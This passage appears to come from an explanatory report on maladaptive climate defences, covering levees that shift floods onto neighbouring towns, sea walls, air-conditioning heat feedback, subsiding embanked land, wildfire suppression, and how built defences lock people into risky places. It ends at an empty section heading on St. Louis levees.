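A rise of 1.7 feet matters most when the water is already near the top of a wall. In 1993 the river came within 27 inches of spilling over Hannibal's new flood wall, and 1.7 feet is three quarters of that margin. A commissioner of the Sny district dismissed the model as "merely an educated guess", while Pike County's emergency director thought it underestimated the flooding he had seen. They disagree about the size of the effect, but it would be very surprising if higher levees on one bank had no effect on the other.

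Hannibal's former mayor responded by campaigning for a taller wall, which could push more water onto someone else. Suppose that raising a levee costs a town $1.5 million a year, prevents $3 million a year in flood damage there, and causes $2 million a year in extra damage to the town across the river. Each town gains $1.5 million a year by raising its levee, whatever the other does. But if both raise their levees, each ends up $500,000 a year worse off than if neither had.

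### Walls around San Francisco Bay

On an open coast, a sea wall reflects waves, which can wash away the beach beside it. It can also deprive other beaches of sand, because many depend on what erodes from nearby bluffs and drifts along the shore. *Economic evaluation of sea-level rise adaptation strongly influenced by hydrodynamic feedbacks* (Hummel, Griffin and colleagues, 2021) cites research from Oregon showing that such walls reduced the value of neighbouring homes by an average of 8% where the owners were not eligible to build walls of their own.

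In a bay, walls can also raise the tide. Low, flat shores store water at high tide and slow it by friction. A wall removes that storage and reflects the tide back into the bay. To model this in San Francisco Bay, Hummel and colleagues divided the shore into 30 stretches of 5 to 75 kilometres. In the model, they walled off one stretch at a time, left the rest unchanged, and calculated the flooding at a very high tide with the sea 50, 100, 150 and 200 centimetres above its 2010 level. They used the flood depths to estimate the damage to existing buildings.

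In the worst case for the neighbours, a wall along the Santa Clara Valley shore caused $723 million of damage elsewhere in a single flood, with 200 centimetres of sea-level rise. Protecting this stretch also exposed as many as 5,900 more people to flooding outside it. The $723 million shouldn't be read as a forecast for this century, because the likely range for sea-level rise by 2100 is 30 to 104 centimetres. At 100 centimetres, protecting stretches of the southern bay mostly reduced damage elsewhere slightly.

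Most walls also prevented more damage than they caused. Protecting the Belmont–Redwood stretch harmed other communities in the southern bay but reduced damage across the bay by more than $1 billion at every sea level. With 200 centimetres of sea-level rise, however, walls at Napa–Sonoma and Mowry increased the total damage by $293 million and $194 million respectively. Both stretches are low and wide, so they can hold a lot of water, and they have relatively few buildings to protect.

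The Napa–Sonoma result is relevant to a decision about Highway 37, which runs along that shore and already floods. California's transport agency could put the road on a levee for about $650 million, or on a causeway that lets the tide through for $2.2 billion or more. Hummel and colleagues argue that this choice should take into account the damage a levee would cause elsewhere. They are right, but that damage may not settle the choice. At $293 million a flood, it would take about six floods to cover the difference in price, and damage on that scale would occur only at a sea level that the bay will probably not reach this century.

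The model also includes only one wall at a time, whereas real communities will build several, and it leaves out the cost of the walls and any damage to roads and farmland. It is good evidence that a wall can move a flood to the other side of a bay, but weaker evidence of how much the walls and flooding would eventually cost.

### Why expensive property gets protected first

A government that can't afford to protect every town also decides who bears the risk when it chooses where to build. Since 1936, the expected benefits of American flood projects have had to exceed their costs, and recent federal policy sets a target of at least 2.5 times the costs. If the benefits are mainly avoided property damage, a district of expensive houses has an advantage over a district of cheap ones with the same population. In this invented example, a levee removes a 2% yearly chance of a flood that would destroy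 a quarter of each home's value.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Value of each home | $600,000 | $150,000 |
| Damage per home in a flood | $150,000 | $37,500 |
| Damage avoided per year | $3 million | $750,000 |
| Cost of the levee per year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Benefits divided by costs | 3 | 0.75 |

District A gets its levee and District B does not, although the same number of families face the same chance of a flood. One reasonable defence of the rule is that District B's levee would cost $1,000 a year per home and save each owner an average of $750, so the owners might do better with the cash. But nobody is offering them the cash, and a loss of $37,500 can ruin a family without savings. Economists can allow for this by giving more weight to a dollar lost by a poorer person. If incomes in District B are a quarter of those in District A,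 and a dollar counts for four times as much there, both levees score 3.

The Corps has faced this criticism for years. A ProPublica investigation, quoted by Planetizen (2018), found that the Corps' calculations favour highly valued property, and that the Corps had concluded that alternatives such as buying out homes were "seldom economically justified". A poor district also has to raise its share of the money, because a local sponsor pays up to 45% of the cost of designing and building a Corps levee and all of the cost of maintaining it (Bradt and Aldy, 2023 draft).

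The evidence on who gains is more mixed than critics suggest. For Corps levees built since 1990, home values rose most, as a share of income, for poorer households, but a large share of a poor family's income can still be a small number of dollars. Data on finished levees also leave out the districts that asked for one and were turned down.

Poorer households also lost the most, relative to their incomes, from levees that protected other people. In the 2025 version of the study, Bradt and Aldy estimate that a levee raises the value of the homes it protects by 3 to 4% and lowers the value of nearby unprotected homes by 1 to 5%. The 2023 draft put the total gain at $862 million and the total loss at $631 million, nearly three quarters of the gain. The draft also contains suggestive evidence that, once a levee was finished, white and Asian households were more likely to move in behind it and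 Black households were more likely to move into areas where it had raised flood risk.

A fall in price hurts whoever owns the house when the levee goes up. Later buyers take on the danger at a discount if they know about it. Bradt and Aldy found some signs that people learn about the change in risk from recent floods, so the first buyers may pay too much.

Federal grants for climate adaptation have a different bias. In *Equity and Efficiency in the Bipartisan Infrastructure Law's Adaptation Investments*, Rudik, Lemoine and Marcheva (2025) found that money from the 2021 law went to areas that had recently suffered more damage from climate hazards, but was less clearly related to projected future damage. An abstract of the paper says that competitive grants reached very poor areas better than money that state or federal officials could spend at their discretion. Rudik and colleagues also warn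 that redirecting funds to disadvantaged areas may take them away from the places most exposed to climate risk. A rule that considers both poverty and exposure can do better at reaching both kinds of places.

In a rule that took effect in January 2025, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2024) adopted procedures for applying federal principles under which agencies are to consider a project's social and environmental effects as well as its economic ones. The Corps can use these principles to justify District B's levee, but they don't guarantee the money. In February 2026 the Army announced that it would direct funds to the projects with "the greatest benefits to the nation" (Dragos-Pritchard, 2026). If officials measure those benefits mainly by the property saved, District A will again rank ahead of District B.

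### A sea wall that held water in

Poor communities that do get a wall may have little control over its design. On the Fijian island of Vanua Levu, United States aid paid for a sea wall to protect a community from rising tides. According to RNZ's *Solving the climate adaptations that can make problems worse*, the wall acted as a dam and trapped water and debris on the landward side. The residents faced less risk from the sea but a new risk from the landward side, while the donor faced neither. The article also describes Bangladesh, where the World Bank is spending $400 million to expand coastal embankments. The new problems there include waterlogged fields and less fertile soil, so much of the harm falls on farmers.

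*Dam(n) seawalls* (Piggott-McKellar, Nunn and colleagues, 2020) presents a Fijian case as an example of maladaptation and calls for measures that suit the site and that local people help to plan, build and maintain. Residents are likely to know where rainwater drains, and a distant engineer could easily miss this. Fiji is now trying a different design, "nature-based seawalls", in a $5.7 million project listed in the Adaptation Fund's *Strengthening the Adaptive Capacity of Coastal Communities of Fiji to Climate Change*. The project began in May 2026 and should finish in 2031, so it is too early to know whether the new seawalls drain any better.

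### Can rules or payments protect the neighbours?

The most direct remedy is to forbid anyone to push water onto a neighbour, but such a rule is hard to enforce. Levee districts that pile up sandbags in an emergency must remove them afterwards, but some don't, and their levees gradually grow. By 2018 the local office of the Corps had spent ten years trying and failing to make the Sny district lower its levees, and the district had joined a campaign to weaken the Corps' authority. A strict rule would also forbid some very good projects, such as the Belmont–Redwood wall.

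Compensation would let that wall go ahead, since a community that gains so much could pay for its neighbours' losses and still benefit. But the neighbours first have to prove those losses. The Corps' model of the Mississippi cost $500,000 and can only be run by experienced engineers, and Pike County's emergency department couldn't afford to hire such an engineer.

Who should pay whom can also change as the sea rises. In the San Francisco model, a wall at San Mateo protects neighbouring Foster City at 50 centimetres of sea-level rise by blocking a route the water would take. At 150 centimetres, the same wall worsens flooding in the area around Foster City. A fair contract would have Foster City pay San Mateo at first and San Mateo pay Foster City later.

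A single authority for the whole river or bay could weigh these effects before anyone builds. Bradt and Aldy found that 30% of the Corps levees they examined affected homes in a county other than the one the levee protected. Those cases need an authority with wider powers than a county government, which could in principle handle the rest alone. The San Francisco Bay Area has no single authority for sea-level rise. Miller, writing on coastal law, notes that the Corps builds coastal defences project by project, each with its own local sponsor.

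Regional planning can also reintroduce the bias towards expensive property. Hummel and colleagues suggest leaving Napa–Sonoma open to the water, which at 200 centimetres would avoid $293 million of damage across the bay in a flood. But it would flood 2,670 people there to spare 2,810 elsewhere, so the case for it rests mainly on the damage avoided. The people who would be flooded are also somewhat more likely to belong to ethnic minorities (64%, against 56% of those spared).

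### Room for the River

The Dutch tried planning for whole rivers after high water in 1993 and 1995. Their Room for the River programme moved dykes inland and lowered floodplains, so the same flow passes at a lower water level. This is the opposite of what the Sny levees do, and people on both banks can benefit. *A programme management approach for supporting a transition to integrated flood management* puts the cost at €2.3 billion and describes the programme as the country's first large one to break with a long history of narrowing its rivers. The original 30 projects were complete by 2018, according to Sydney Business Insights' *Making room for the rivers*.

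The extra room came from land that people were using. At Noordwaard, in the south-west, the government turned a farmed polder (low land enclosed by dykes) into an active floodplain. Green European Journal's *Land to the River* cites official figures that more than 60,000 people now face a significantly lower risk of flooding. The households in the polder had to leave the area or move onto newly built mounds. OiEau, a French water organisation, describes a €351 million project at Nijmegen that included moving a dyke. The government had to compensate the displaced owners and occupiers, and engineers have to watch for groundwater seeping into the area around Lent.

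The Dutch also asked a small group to give something up for a larger one. Unlike at the Sny, the government identified those people beforehand and, at Nijmegen, owed them compensation. Some other residents benefited. Delta's *'Room for the Rivers' programme benefits households and municipalities* reports research finding that some houses are worth 15% more than they would be with ordinary dyke-raising.

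The approach has become harder to defend on cost, because many Dutch dykes need strengthening whether or not the river has more room. The Netherlands Court of Audit puts the current reinforcement programme at more than €13 billion by 2050. If engineers have to rebuild a dyke anyway, making it a little higher may cost much less than moving a village. *Room for Rivers*, a study of the Rhine and Meuse, argues in response that a fair comparison must count all the benefits of a wider river, including reductions in risk, which it sets out to quantify. One likely benefit is that less water pours through a broken dyke when the river is lower.

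## Which adaptations make the hazard itself worse?

Air conditioners add to the heat that leads people to buy them. An air conditioner cools a bedroom by pumping its heat into the street. The street gets slightly warmer, so the neighbours run their own air conditioners harder, which warms it further. This differs from the levees along the Mississippi, which move water from one town to another.

Suppose a street needs 100 units of cooling, and each unit that people use creates a need for g more units. If g is 0.2, the first 100 units create a need for 20 more, those 20 create a need for 4 more, and so on. The total is 100 × (1 + g + g² + …), which equals 100 / (1 − g), or 125 units, a quarter more than the original need. If g were 0.5, the need would double, and if g were 1 or more, no amount of cooling would be enough.

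A feedback can reduce a benefit without outweighing it. If the street's residents stop at their first 100 units of cooling, the extra heat cancels 20 and they are still 80 units better off. But a household without an air conditioner gets only the extra heat, so any feedback leaves it worse off.

### How much do air conditioners heat a city?

Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, a review of research on waste heat, use the same formula for street temperatures:

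ΔT = ΔT₀ / (1 − g)

ΔT₀ is the warming that an initial release of heat would cause if nobody changed their energy use in response. Researchers find g by dividing the extra heat that buildings release per degree of warming by the extra heat that the street air loses per degree.

In a simulation of Osaka, g was about 10% in commercial districts and 20% in residential ones. For each degree of warming, offices released an extra 4.87 watts of heat per square metre, compared with 1.15 to 1.42 watts in residential areas. But g was higher in residential areas because the air there lost heat much more slowly, so each extra watt warmed it more. Li and colleagues call the findings on feedback preliminary because so few studies have measured it.

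If waste heat would have warmed a residential street by 0.4°C without the feedback, a g of 20% raises this to 0.5°C. Someone whose flat is 6°C cooler than it would otherwise be loses very little from this, so a g of 20% doesn't mean that air conditioning loses a fifth of its benefit.

The best field evidence on the warming itself comes from Tokyo and Osaka, where Kikegawa and colleagues compared commercial and residential districts in 2014. The heat released in the commercial districts fell by about half at weekends but hardly changed in the residential ones. On calm, clear days the temperature gap between them narrowed in proportion. The researchers calculated that each watt of heat per square metre warmed the afternoon air by about 0.01°C. Their figure covers heat from cars and other electrical equipment as well as air conditioners.

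The effect is probably stronger at night, because the air mixes less. The median estimate in the studies that Li and colleagues collected is 0.007°C of warming for each extra watt per square metre on summer days and 0.040°C on summer nights. An extra 20 watts per square metre would then warm the street by about 0.14°C during the day but 0.8°C at night, when people without air conditioning are trying to sleep.

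*Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) gives a larger figure, describing Tokyo's streets as "measured" to be about 2°C warmer because of air conditioning. It cites a 2007 study by Ohashi and colleagues, which Li and colleagues list among the modelling work, so the 2°C is probably a simulated result.

### Does air conditioning warm the whole planet?

Cooling buildings takes about 2,900 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, according to the International Energy Agency's *Cooling a hotter world* (2026). That is around 10% of the world's electricity use, and cooling accounts for 30% of demand at peak times. *Air conditioning causes around 3% of greenhouse gas emissions*, according to the Our World in Data article of that title. The Journal's *Keeping cool saves thousands of lives yearly* reports a United Nations figure of 4.5 billion tons of emissions a year, which implies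 a share more than twice as large, perhaps because it includes other kinds of cooling such as refrigeration.

Zhang and colleagues estimate in *Rising air conditioning use intensifies global warming* (2026) that emissions from air conditioning between 2010 and 2050 will warm the world by 0.05°C (range 0.03 to 0.07°C) in a middle-of-the-road scenario. They attribute only about 8.3% of this to cooling demand created by climate change, so the feedback loop between warming and air conditioning adds only about 0.004°C. Most of the growth in air conditioning comes from people who can now afford it, and many of them would have wanted it in the old climate too. The University of Birmingham's press release about the research, *Air-con heat relief significantly worsens climate change*, nonetheless warns of an "arms race" with the heat.

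The 0.05°C figure may be too low. In the scenario, cooling uses 4,493 terawatt-hours in 2050, but the International Energy Agency expects demand to reach about 4,500 by 2035. How much this matters depends on how quickly power stations stop burning fossil fuels.

### Who gains from air conditioning and who loses?

Air conditioning saves many lives. Kai Chen, an epidemiologist at Yale, and his colleagues analysed almost 30 million American deaths from 2010 to 2020 and estimated that home air conditioning prevented 5,267 heat-related deaths a year, Nature Asia reports. Our World in Data's *How can the world reduce deaths from extreme heat?* summarises work by Barreca and colleagues, who found that the effect of very hot days on American deaths fell by 75% over the twentieth century, mostly after 1960, as air conditioning spread. Better medical care may explain some of that fall.

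A study from Ontario comes closer to isolating the effect. In 2020 the province required nursing homes to install air conditioning, and 336 homes then installed it. *Air Conditioning in Nursing Homes and Mortality During Extreme Heat* counts 308 deaths in these homes on days of extreme heat, and estimates that there would have been 341 without the new air conditioning.

It's very unlikely that the extra warming kills as many people through heat as air conditioning saves. IIR's *Cooling for health* cites an estimate from the *Lancet* that air conditioning potentially saves 114,000 lives a year worldwide, and United Nations officials put deaths from heat at about half a million. To cancel the benefit, the extra 0.05°C would have to increase heat deaths by nearly a quarter. This comparison leaves out the other harms of warming, such as floods and failed crops, and the warming will outlast the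 air conditioners. But the gap is wide enough that, for the world as a whole, the warming seems to reduce the benefit rather than reverse it.

Waste heat from air conditioners mostly harms people who don't have one. *Air conditioning and the future electricity system in Great Britain* notes that this heat makes buildings without air conditioning overheat more and directly affects people outdoors. Of the 3.5 billion people who live in hot climates, only about 15% owned an air conditioner in 2021, according to the IEA's *Sustainable, Affordable Cooling Can Save Tens of Thousands of Lives Each Year*.

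*The 2025 Lancet Countdown Latin America report* calls widespread reliance on household air conditioning "maladaptive" because of its energy use and emissions. The label fits the definition used for levees when applied to people without air conditioning, because their risk goes up. But the report also estimates that air conditioning potentially prevented 18% of the region's heat deaths, and only 27% of households have it. Helping more poor households buy efficient units might do more good than discouraging everyone from using air conditioning.

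Much of the side effect is also avoidable. Chen told The Journal that more than half of the cases his team examined could count as overuse, and that the extra cooling saved no more lives. An air conditioner set to 26°C with a fan running feels as comfortable as one set to 24°C without a fan, and uses about 25% less energy. Over a day, the heat an air conditioner adds to the city comes mainly from the electricity it uses, because most of the heat it pumps out of a room came in from outside. More efficient machines therefore heat the city less, as well as helping the climate.

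### When pumping water makes the next drought worse

A farmer whose crops are dying in a drought can pump groundwater. This makes sense if rain refills the aquifer afterwards. Suppose rain adds 100 units of water a year, and farmers pump 90 units in a normal year and 150 in a drought. If there is one drought every ten years, the aquifer gains 90 units over the nine normal years and loses 50 in the drought, so it recovers. If there is a drought every five years, the aquifer gains only 40 units between droughts and loses 50 in each one, so farmers enter each drought with less water in reserve than the last.

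The pumping makes the water shortage worse, even though rainfall is unchanged. Farmers with shallow wells run out first, even if they pumped very little. Farmers have little reason to cut back alone, because their neighbours can pump whatever they leave in the ground. A desalination plant like Melbourne's avoids this problem, though it needs far more energy.

Pumping can also make the land sink. Water pressure in an aquifer helps hold up the ground above it. When the pressure drops, layers of clay compress, and most of this compression is permanent. According to the US Geological Survey, land near Mendota, in California's San Joaquin Valley, sank more than 8.5 metres between 1925 and 1977, mainly because farmers pumped groundwater for irrigation. Even a small fraction of that would matter on a coast, and sinking land is part of the reason Jakarta needs a sea wall.

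### Why embanked land in Bangladesh sinks

In coastal Bangladesh, the land sinks partly because embankments keep out silt. The islands in the south-west of the Ganges-Brahmaputra delta used to flood at high tide, and each flood left a thin layer of silt. After major floods in 1954 and 1955 and years of famine, the authorities built high earth embankments around many of these islands to protect rice fields, as *Salinization and arsenic contamination of surface water in southwest Bangladesh* recounts. Rogers and Overeem, in *Doomed to drown?*, count 139 of these embanked islands, or polders, with about 6,000 kilometres of dykes.

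In *Flood risk of natural and embanked landscapes on the Ganges-Brahmaputra tidal delta* (2015), Auerbach and colleagues reported that islands embanked in the 1960s had lost 1.0 to 1.5 metres of elevation, while the neighbouring Sundarbans mangrove forest, which has no embankments, had stayed comparatively stable. This comparison is more informative than measuring the embanked islands alone, because the sea rose around both.

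The forest differs from the polders in other ways, though. Farmers cleared the trees from the polders, and the drained soil compacted faster. According to *Sediment delivery to sustain the Ganges-Brahmaputra delta under climate change*, silt in the natural parts of the delta builds up fast enough to match a relative sea-level rise of 0.5 to 1.5 centimetres a year. Over 50 years that comes to 25 to 75 centimetres, so the missing silt probably explains only part of the loss. Auerbach and colleagues also mention that tides have become higher across the region.

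Embankments keep silt from settling on the fields, so it settles in the channels outside and raises their beds. *Climate Change, Ecological Modernization, and Disaster Management* describes how rainwater then cannot drain from the polders, and how storm surges can overtop the embankments more easily. In two of the districts it covers, nearly half the sluice gates were out of order.

This feedback keeps building, whereas the one in the cooling formula settles at a fixed level. Li and colleagues estimate that street air reaches a new balance within minutes of a change in waste heat. A polder that has lost 1.0 to 1.5 metres in about 50 years has fallen behind by 2 or 3 centimetres a year, and it will keep falling behind for as long as the embankment keeps out the silt. The embankment may therefore be well worth having for its first few decades and still leave the residents' grandchildren in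 more danger than if it had never been built.

The danger became clear in 2009, when embankments on several large islands failed during Cyclone Aila. The tide flooded large areas of land for up to two years before people could repair the breaches. But the tide also left tens of centimetres of silt, equal to decades of normal deposits. Auerbach and colleagues concluded that controlled breaches of embankments might raise the land.

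In tidal river management, Bangladeshis cut an embankment around a low-lying area, let the tide bring in silt for a few years, and then close the gap. If each round added 30 centimetres, land that had lost a metre would need more than three rounds to recover, and its farmers would have to give up their usual crops each time. The scheme can work only if someone pays them to wait. *Impacts of natural and human drivers on the multi-decadal morphological evolution*, a modelling study of deltas, warns that the alternative of leaving existing polders as they are can end in "irreversible catastrophe", and that removing the dykes is often politically unacceptable.

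### Does putting out fires make wildfires worse?

Fire crews can put out a small, slow fire but can do little about an intense one in hot, windy weather. Putting out the mild fires leaves dead wood and undergrowth that would have burned, so the next fire has more fuel. Foresters call this the fire suppression paradox.

*Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) describes a further effect, called the suppression bias. Even if the fuel never changed, the fires that escape would be more severe on average than the ones that crews put out. An invented example shows how the two effects differ. A forest has 90 mild fires of 10 hectares each and 10 severe fires of 100 hectares each. Crews put out 90% of the mild fires and 10% of the severe ones.

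| | Area burned by mild fires | Area burned by severe fires | Total | Severe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 900 ha | 1,000 ha | 1,900 ha | 53% |
| Suppression, same fuel | 90 ha | 900 ha | 990 ha | 91% |
| Suppression, and extra fuel doubles the size of severe fires | 90 ha | 1,800 ha | 1,890 ha | 95% |

In the second row, the average fire is much more severe, but severe fires burn less land than before. The crews don't make the hazard worse until fuel builds up. In this example, severe fires have to grow by more than about 11% before they burn more land than they would have without suppression.

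Kreider and colleagues isolated the bias by simulating millions of fires, running each with the same weather and fuel but different levels of suppression. With the most aggressive suppression, the share of burned land that burned at high severity more than doubled. Average severity rose as much as it would from 102 years of climate change under a high-emissions scenario. The area burned also doubled every 14 years as the climate dried, compared with every 39 years without suppression.

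The "102 years" belongs to the second row of the table, not the third, because the model leaves out fuel that builds up when crews put out earlier fires. In the model, suppression can only shrink a fire. The area burned grows faster with suppression because it starts from a much lower level, but it never overtakes the area that would burn without suppression. Another simulation, *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, found that strong active suppression could reduce the area burned in a Mediterranean landscape by up to about 89%.

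Kreider and colleagues still have a good case for letting more mild fires burn, because those fires clear fuel and often do little harm. When they simulated crews who left mild fires alone and concentrated on the more intense ones, the share of burned land that burned at high severity was about 15 to 17% lower than with no suppression at all. Fires in protected areas, where crews usually intervene less, tend to be less severe, which gives this some support outside the model. But almost no landscape is entirely free of suppression, so researchers have little to compare suppressed landscapes with.

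Letting fires burn means more days of light smoke, and a mild fire can turn dangerous when the wind changes. Fire agencies can accept these drawbacks in a remote forest, or burn the undergrowth themselves in safe weather. They have much less freedom to do either near a town, and each new house at the edge of the forest gives them another reason to put out every fire they can.

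## Why are defences hard to give up once they are built?

Once people build houses behind a levee, a government cannot let the levee decay without flooding the houses. Houses at the edge of a forest limit a government in the same way. Defences are also hard to give up because walls and pipes last for decades, public bodies have a duty to maintain them, and the people these defences protect are voters.

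### Four sources of lock-in

Roads, pipes and pumps behind a sea wall can serve a town for fifty years, but may be useless without the wall. A working paper, *Sea Level Rise and Coastal Infrastructure* (2026), examines whether coastal governments should extend sewers to homes whose septic systems are more likely to fail as the sea rises. Properties with sewer access were worth 30% more per acre than those without, so buyers value it. But a town that extends its sewers will have more property at stake when it next has to choose between defending the coast and leaving it.

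Settlement can outlast the defence that attracted it. In *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, Ouazad and Kahn (2025) simulated a levee that protects part of a city for ten years and then disappears. The levee changed the neighbourhood for more than fifty years. One reason is that developers can add houses quickly when people want them, but an unpopular district shrinks only as fast as its houses decay. If 1% decay each year, about 60% remain after 50 years. People also like to live where others already do, and moving is expensive.

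Institutions also cause lock-in. Before 1936, the American government generally left flood protection to local levee districts, which had to raise their own money. The Flood Control Act of that year funded 202 federal projects, worth about $6.1 billion in 2023 prices, and Congress passed several more such acts over the next fifty years. Ouazad and Kahn found that construction peaked roughly two decades after an act, by which time many of the politicians who voted for it had probably left office. Dutch water authorities must strengthen any main dyke that falls short of the legal standard, so they can't decide that one is no longer worth the money.

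The people who benefit from a defence also have much more reason to campaign than the people who pay for it. Suppose a levee costs $5 million a year to maintain and saves 2,000 households $2,000 a year each, or $4 million in total. If a million taxpayers share the cost, each of them would save only $5 a year by getting rid of the levee, while each household behind it would lose 400 times as much. A politician who proposes to abandon it will hear mainly from the households. Congress met this kind of opposition when it tried to phase out flood insurance discounts in 2012, and two years later it had to slow the premium increases.

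Many of those households have also paid for the levee through the price of their home. In Ouazad and Kahn's data, house values in neighbourhoods with levees had risen by about 15% by 1960 relative to others in the same county, although much of this was probably poorer neighbourhoods catching up. The gain from the levee went to whoever owned a house when prices rose to reflect it. Later buyers paid the higher price and missed that gain, but would lose money if the levee were removed, which makes the complaint harder to dismiss.

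### Why standing houses count and sunk costs don't

As with Santa Barbara's desalination plant, the money a town has already spent on a sea wall is no reason to keep the wall. Suppose maintaining it for the next 30 years would cost $40 million. The town should keep the wall if doing so would prevent $90 million of losses, but not if it would prevent only $15 million.

The houses behind the wall do count in deciding whether to keep it, because the people living in them would be worse off if they had to move or live with floods. How much worse off they would be matters, but the original cost of the houses is as irrelevant as the original cost of the wall. It can therefore be right to keep a wall even if building it was a mistake.

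This reason for keeping the wall gets weaker as the houses age. If the wall and most of the houses will need replacing in about 2060, the town can leave much more cheaply then than in 2040. But if it lets people build new houses in 2055, it loses that chance. So a town that wants to keep the option of leaving has to control building long before it decides whether to go.

### The promise not to build a levee

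Developers and buyers can predict that a government will want to protect houses once they exist. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, used a floodplain to illustrate the problem this creates, though they were mainly interested in policies such as taxes and interest rates. The background paper for the Nobel Prize (2004) in economics describes their central insight as a problem of time consistency. A plan that is best when the government announces it may no longer be best once people have acted on it.

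In this example, each household chooses between a safe site and a site on a floodplain. A levee stops every flood, and taxpayers across the country pay for it. The figures are invented and could stand for thousands of dollars a year.

| | Value of the site | Expected flood loss | Cost of the levee per household | What the household gets | What society gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe site | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
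| Floodplain, no levee | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Floodplain, with levee | 10 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 7 |

Society does best when everyone lives on the safe sites. If households believed the government would never build a levee, they would choose those sites, because they would get 8 there and only 5 on the floodplain. But once houses stand on the floodplain, a levee costs 3 per household and prevents a loss of 5, so a sensible government builds it. Households foresee this and settle on the floodplain, where they get 10, but after the cost of the levee society is left with 7 per household instead of 8.

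The loss in this example occurs because the government cannot convincingly promise, before anyone moves in, that it won't build the levee. The government acts reasonably when it builds the levee, and better flood maps would not help because nobody misjudges the river.

The government's weakness does harm only when a safe site is worth between 7 and 10. If safe sites were worth 6, society would do better with a protected floodplain (7), and a government that kept people off it would be making a mistake. If safe sites were worth 11, nobody would want to live on the floodplain even with a free levee.

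The number of houses matters too, because a levee costs much the same however many it protects. If it costs 3 per household for 100 households, the total is 300. With only 40 houses, it would prevent losses of just 200, or 5 per household, so the government wouldn't build it. It becomes worth building at 60 houses. A single family that expects to have no neighbours will therefore stay away, but a developer who can build 100 houses at once can be fairly confident of getting a levee. A government also doesn't have to keep everyone off the floodplain, as long as it acts while there are still few houses.

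In Kydland and Prescott's example, an obvious remedy is a law against building on the floodplain. Another is to make floodplain households pay for the levee. They would then get 7 on the floodplain, so they would choose the safe site, which gives them 8. A household that valued the floodplain site at 12 could still move there and leave society better off, with 9 instead of 8. But households would prefer the safe site only if they had to pay more than two thirds of the levee's cost. Local sponsors pay no more than half the cost of building a levee with the Army Corps of Engineers, and households that paid half would still get 8.5 on the floodplain.

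A government could also adopt a rule in advance. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives the example of a rule that allows no flood relief. If people believed it, few would build in dangerous places. But once a big flood left thousands of families homeless, the government would probably break the rule. A building ban is easier to keep because enforcing it means rejecting a developer's plan rather than refusing help to families who have lost their homes.

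### How large is the problem in Jakarta?

Jakarta, the world's second-largest city, has been sinking by an average of 7.5 centimetres a year, according to Jevoncia, in *The perils of mega protection infrastructure*. At that rate it sinks a metre in about 13 years, not counting any rise in sea level. After a major flood in 2013, the Indonesian government launched a plan to close Jakarta Bay with a 32-kilometre offshore wall and reclaim 5,100 hectares of land. Octavianti and Charles, in *Disaster Capitalism?*, examine whether fear about the city sinking helped push through a project that suited developers. If the project did suit them, developers would have been ready to defend the wall before anyone lived behind it.

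Hsiao (2023), in *Sea Level Rise and Urban Adaptation in Jakarta*, studied how the promise of a sea wall affects the city. The method, described in lecture slides by Balboni and Hsiao (2023), *Sea Level Rise*, combines models of where residents want to live and where developers build with estimates of flood risk and the cost of a sea wall. Because buildings last, development today changes what a later government will choose to defend. Hsiao found that expecting public defence caused "severe lock-in" and limited migration inland, even in the long run. Incentives to develop land further inland reduced the problem. A later abstract, Hsiao (2024), *Sea Level Rise and Urban Adaptation*, describes the effect as a delay in moving inland.

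In the slides, coastal residents can force a local government to defend them, and the local government can then force the national one. Today's government can also force a future one to keep paying, because the future government cannot prevent building that has already happened.

Property prices in Jakarta are part of the evidence. According to the slides, flood risk alone can't explain them, but the expectation of a defence can. This argument is reasonable if buyers understand the risk, and the 2023 paper assumes that residents and developers take it into account. But buyers who underestimated the danger would also pay too much, so the prices could reflect a false sense of security. In that case, an accurate map of the risk might achieve some of what Hsiao expects from inland incentives.

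Jakarta's residents also can't be sure of getting the defence they expect. The first phase of the wall project was due in 2016, but Jevoncia reports only partial progress. The government still plans to expand the scheme. RRI's *Indonesia Links Sea-Level Rise Risk Assessment to Giant Sea Wall Plans* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Indonesia was preparing to build a giant wall along the northern coast of Java. An existing wall at Muara Baru leaked in December 2025 and let the tide into several neighbourhoods. The Jakarta Post's *Leaking Jakarta seawall raises concern over rising sea level, maintenance* (2025) links the leak to a lack of regular maintenance. In the earlier example, people who settle on the floodplain because they expect a levee get 5, the worst result in the table, for as long as the levee is late or broken.

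### Roads on the coast of Vietnam

Roads, like sea walls, can tie people to a coast. Balboni's *In Harm's Way?* (2024) studies the roads that Vietnam improved between 2000 and 2010, many of them on low coastal land. A one-metre rise in sea level would flood about 5% of the country. To estimate how much the improvements raised people's welfare, she built a model in which people choose where to live and work, moving is costly, and roads make trade cheaper.

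The gain was 1.73% if the sea never rose, but 1.13% if it rose by one metre over 100 years, because the water would cover some of the roads or the places they served. Balboni then simulated other ways of spending the same money. In one, she connected pairs of places with large potential for trade, a rule similar to those planners use. In another, she used a more elaborate rule to choose the roads that would add most to welfare by improving access to markets. She ran each with and without the requirement to avoid the most vulnerable areas.

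| How the planner chooses roads | Extra gain over the real roads if the sea doesn't rise | Extra gain if it rises by one metre |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, anywhere | 1.03% | 1.26% |
| Simple rule, avoiding vulnerable areas | 0.93% | 1.30% |
| Elaborate rule, anywhere | 1.24% | 1.39% |
| Elaborate rule, avoiding vulnerable areas | 0.83% | 1.47% |

Avoiding the vulnerable areas becomes the better choice once the sea rises, but only by 0.04 or 0.08 percentage points. Most of the possible gain comes from choosing better roads in general. Even under the rules that avoid the riskiest land, many roads end up near the coast because so many people already live there.

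The advantage of avoiding vulnerable areas also takes a long time to appear. Under the simple rule, avoiding them is the better choice only if the planner looks beyond 2035, and under the elaborate rule only beyond 2050. A minister who cares only about the next ten years would build on the coast even without a commitment problem, so short-sightedness may explain some of what looks like one. The study concerns roads, so it can't show how hard it would be to give up a dyke, but roads that bring people to the coast also create more reason to build one.

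### Levees in St. Louis

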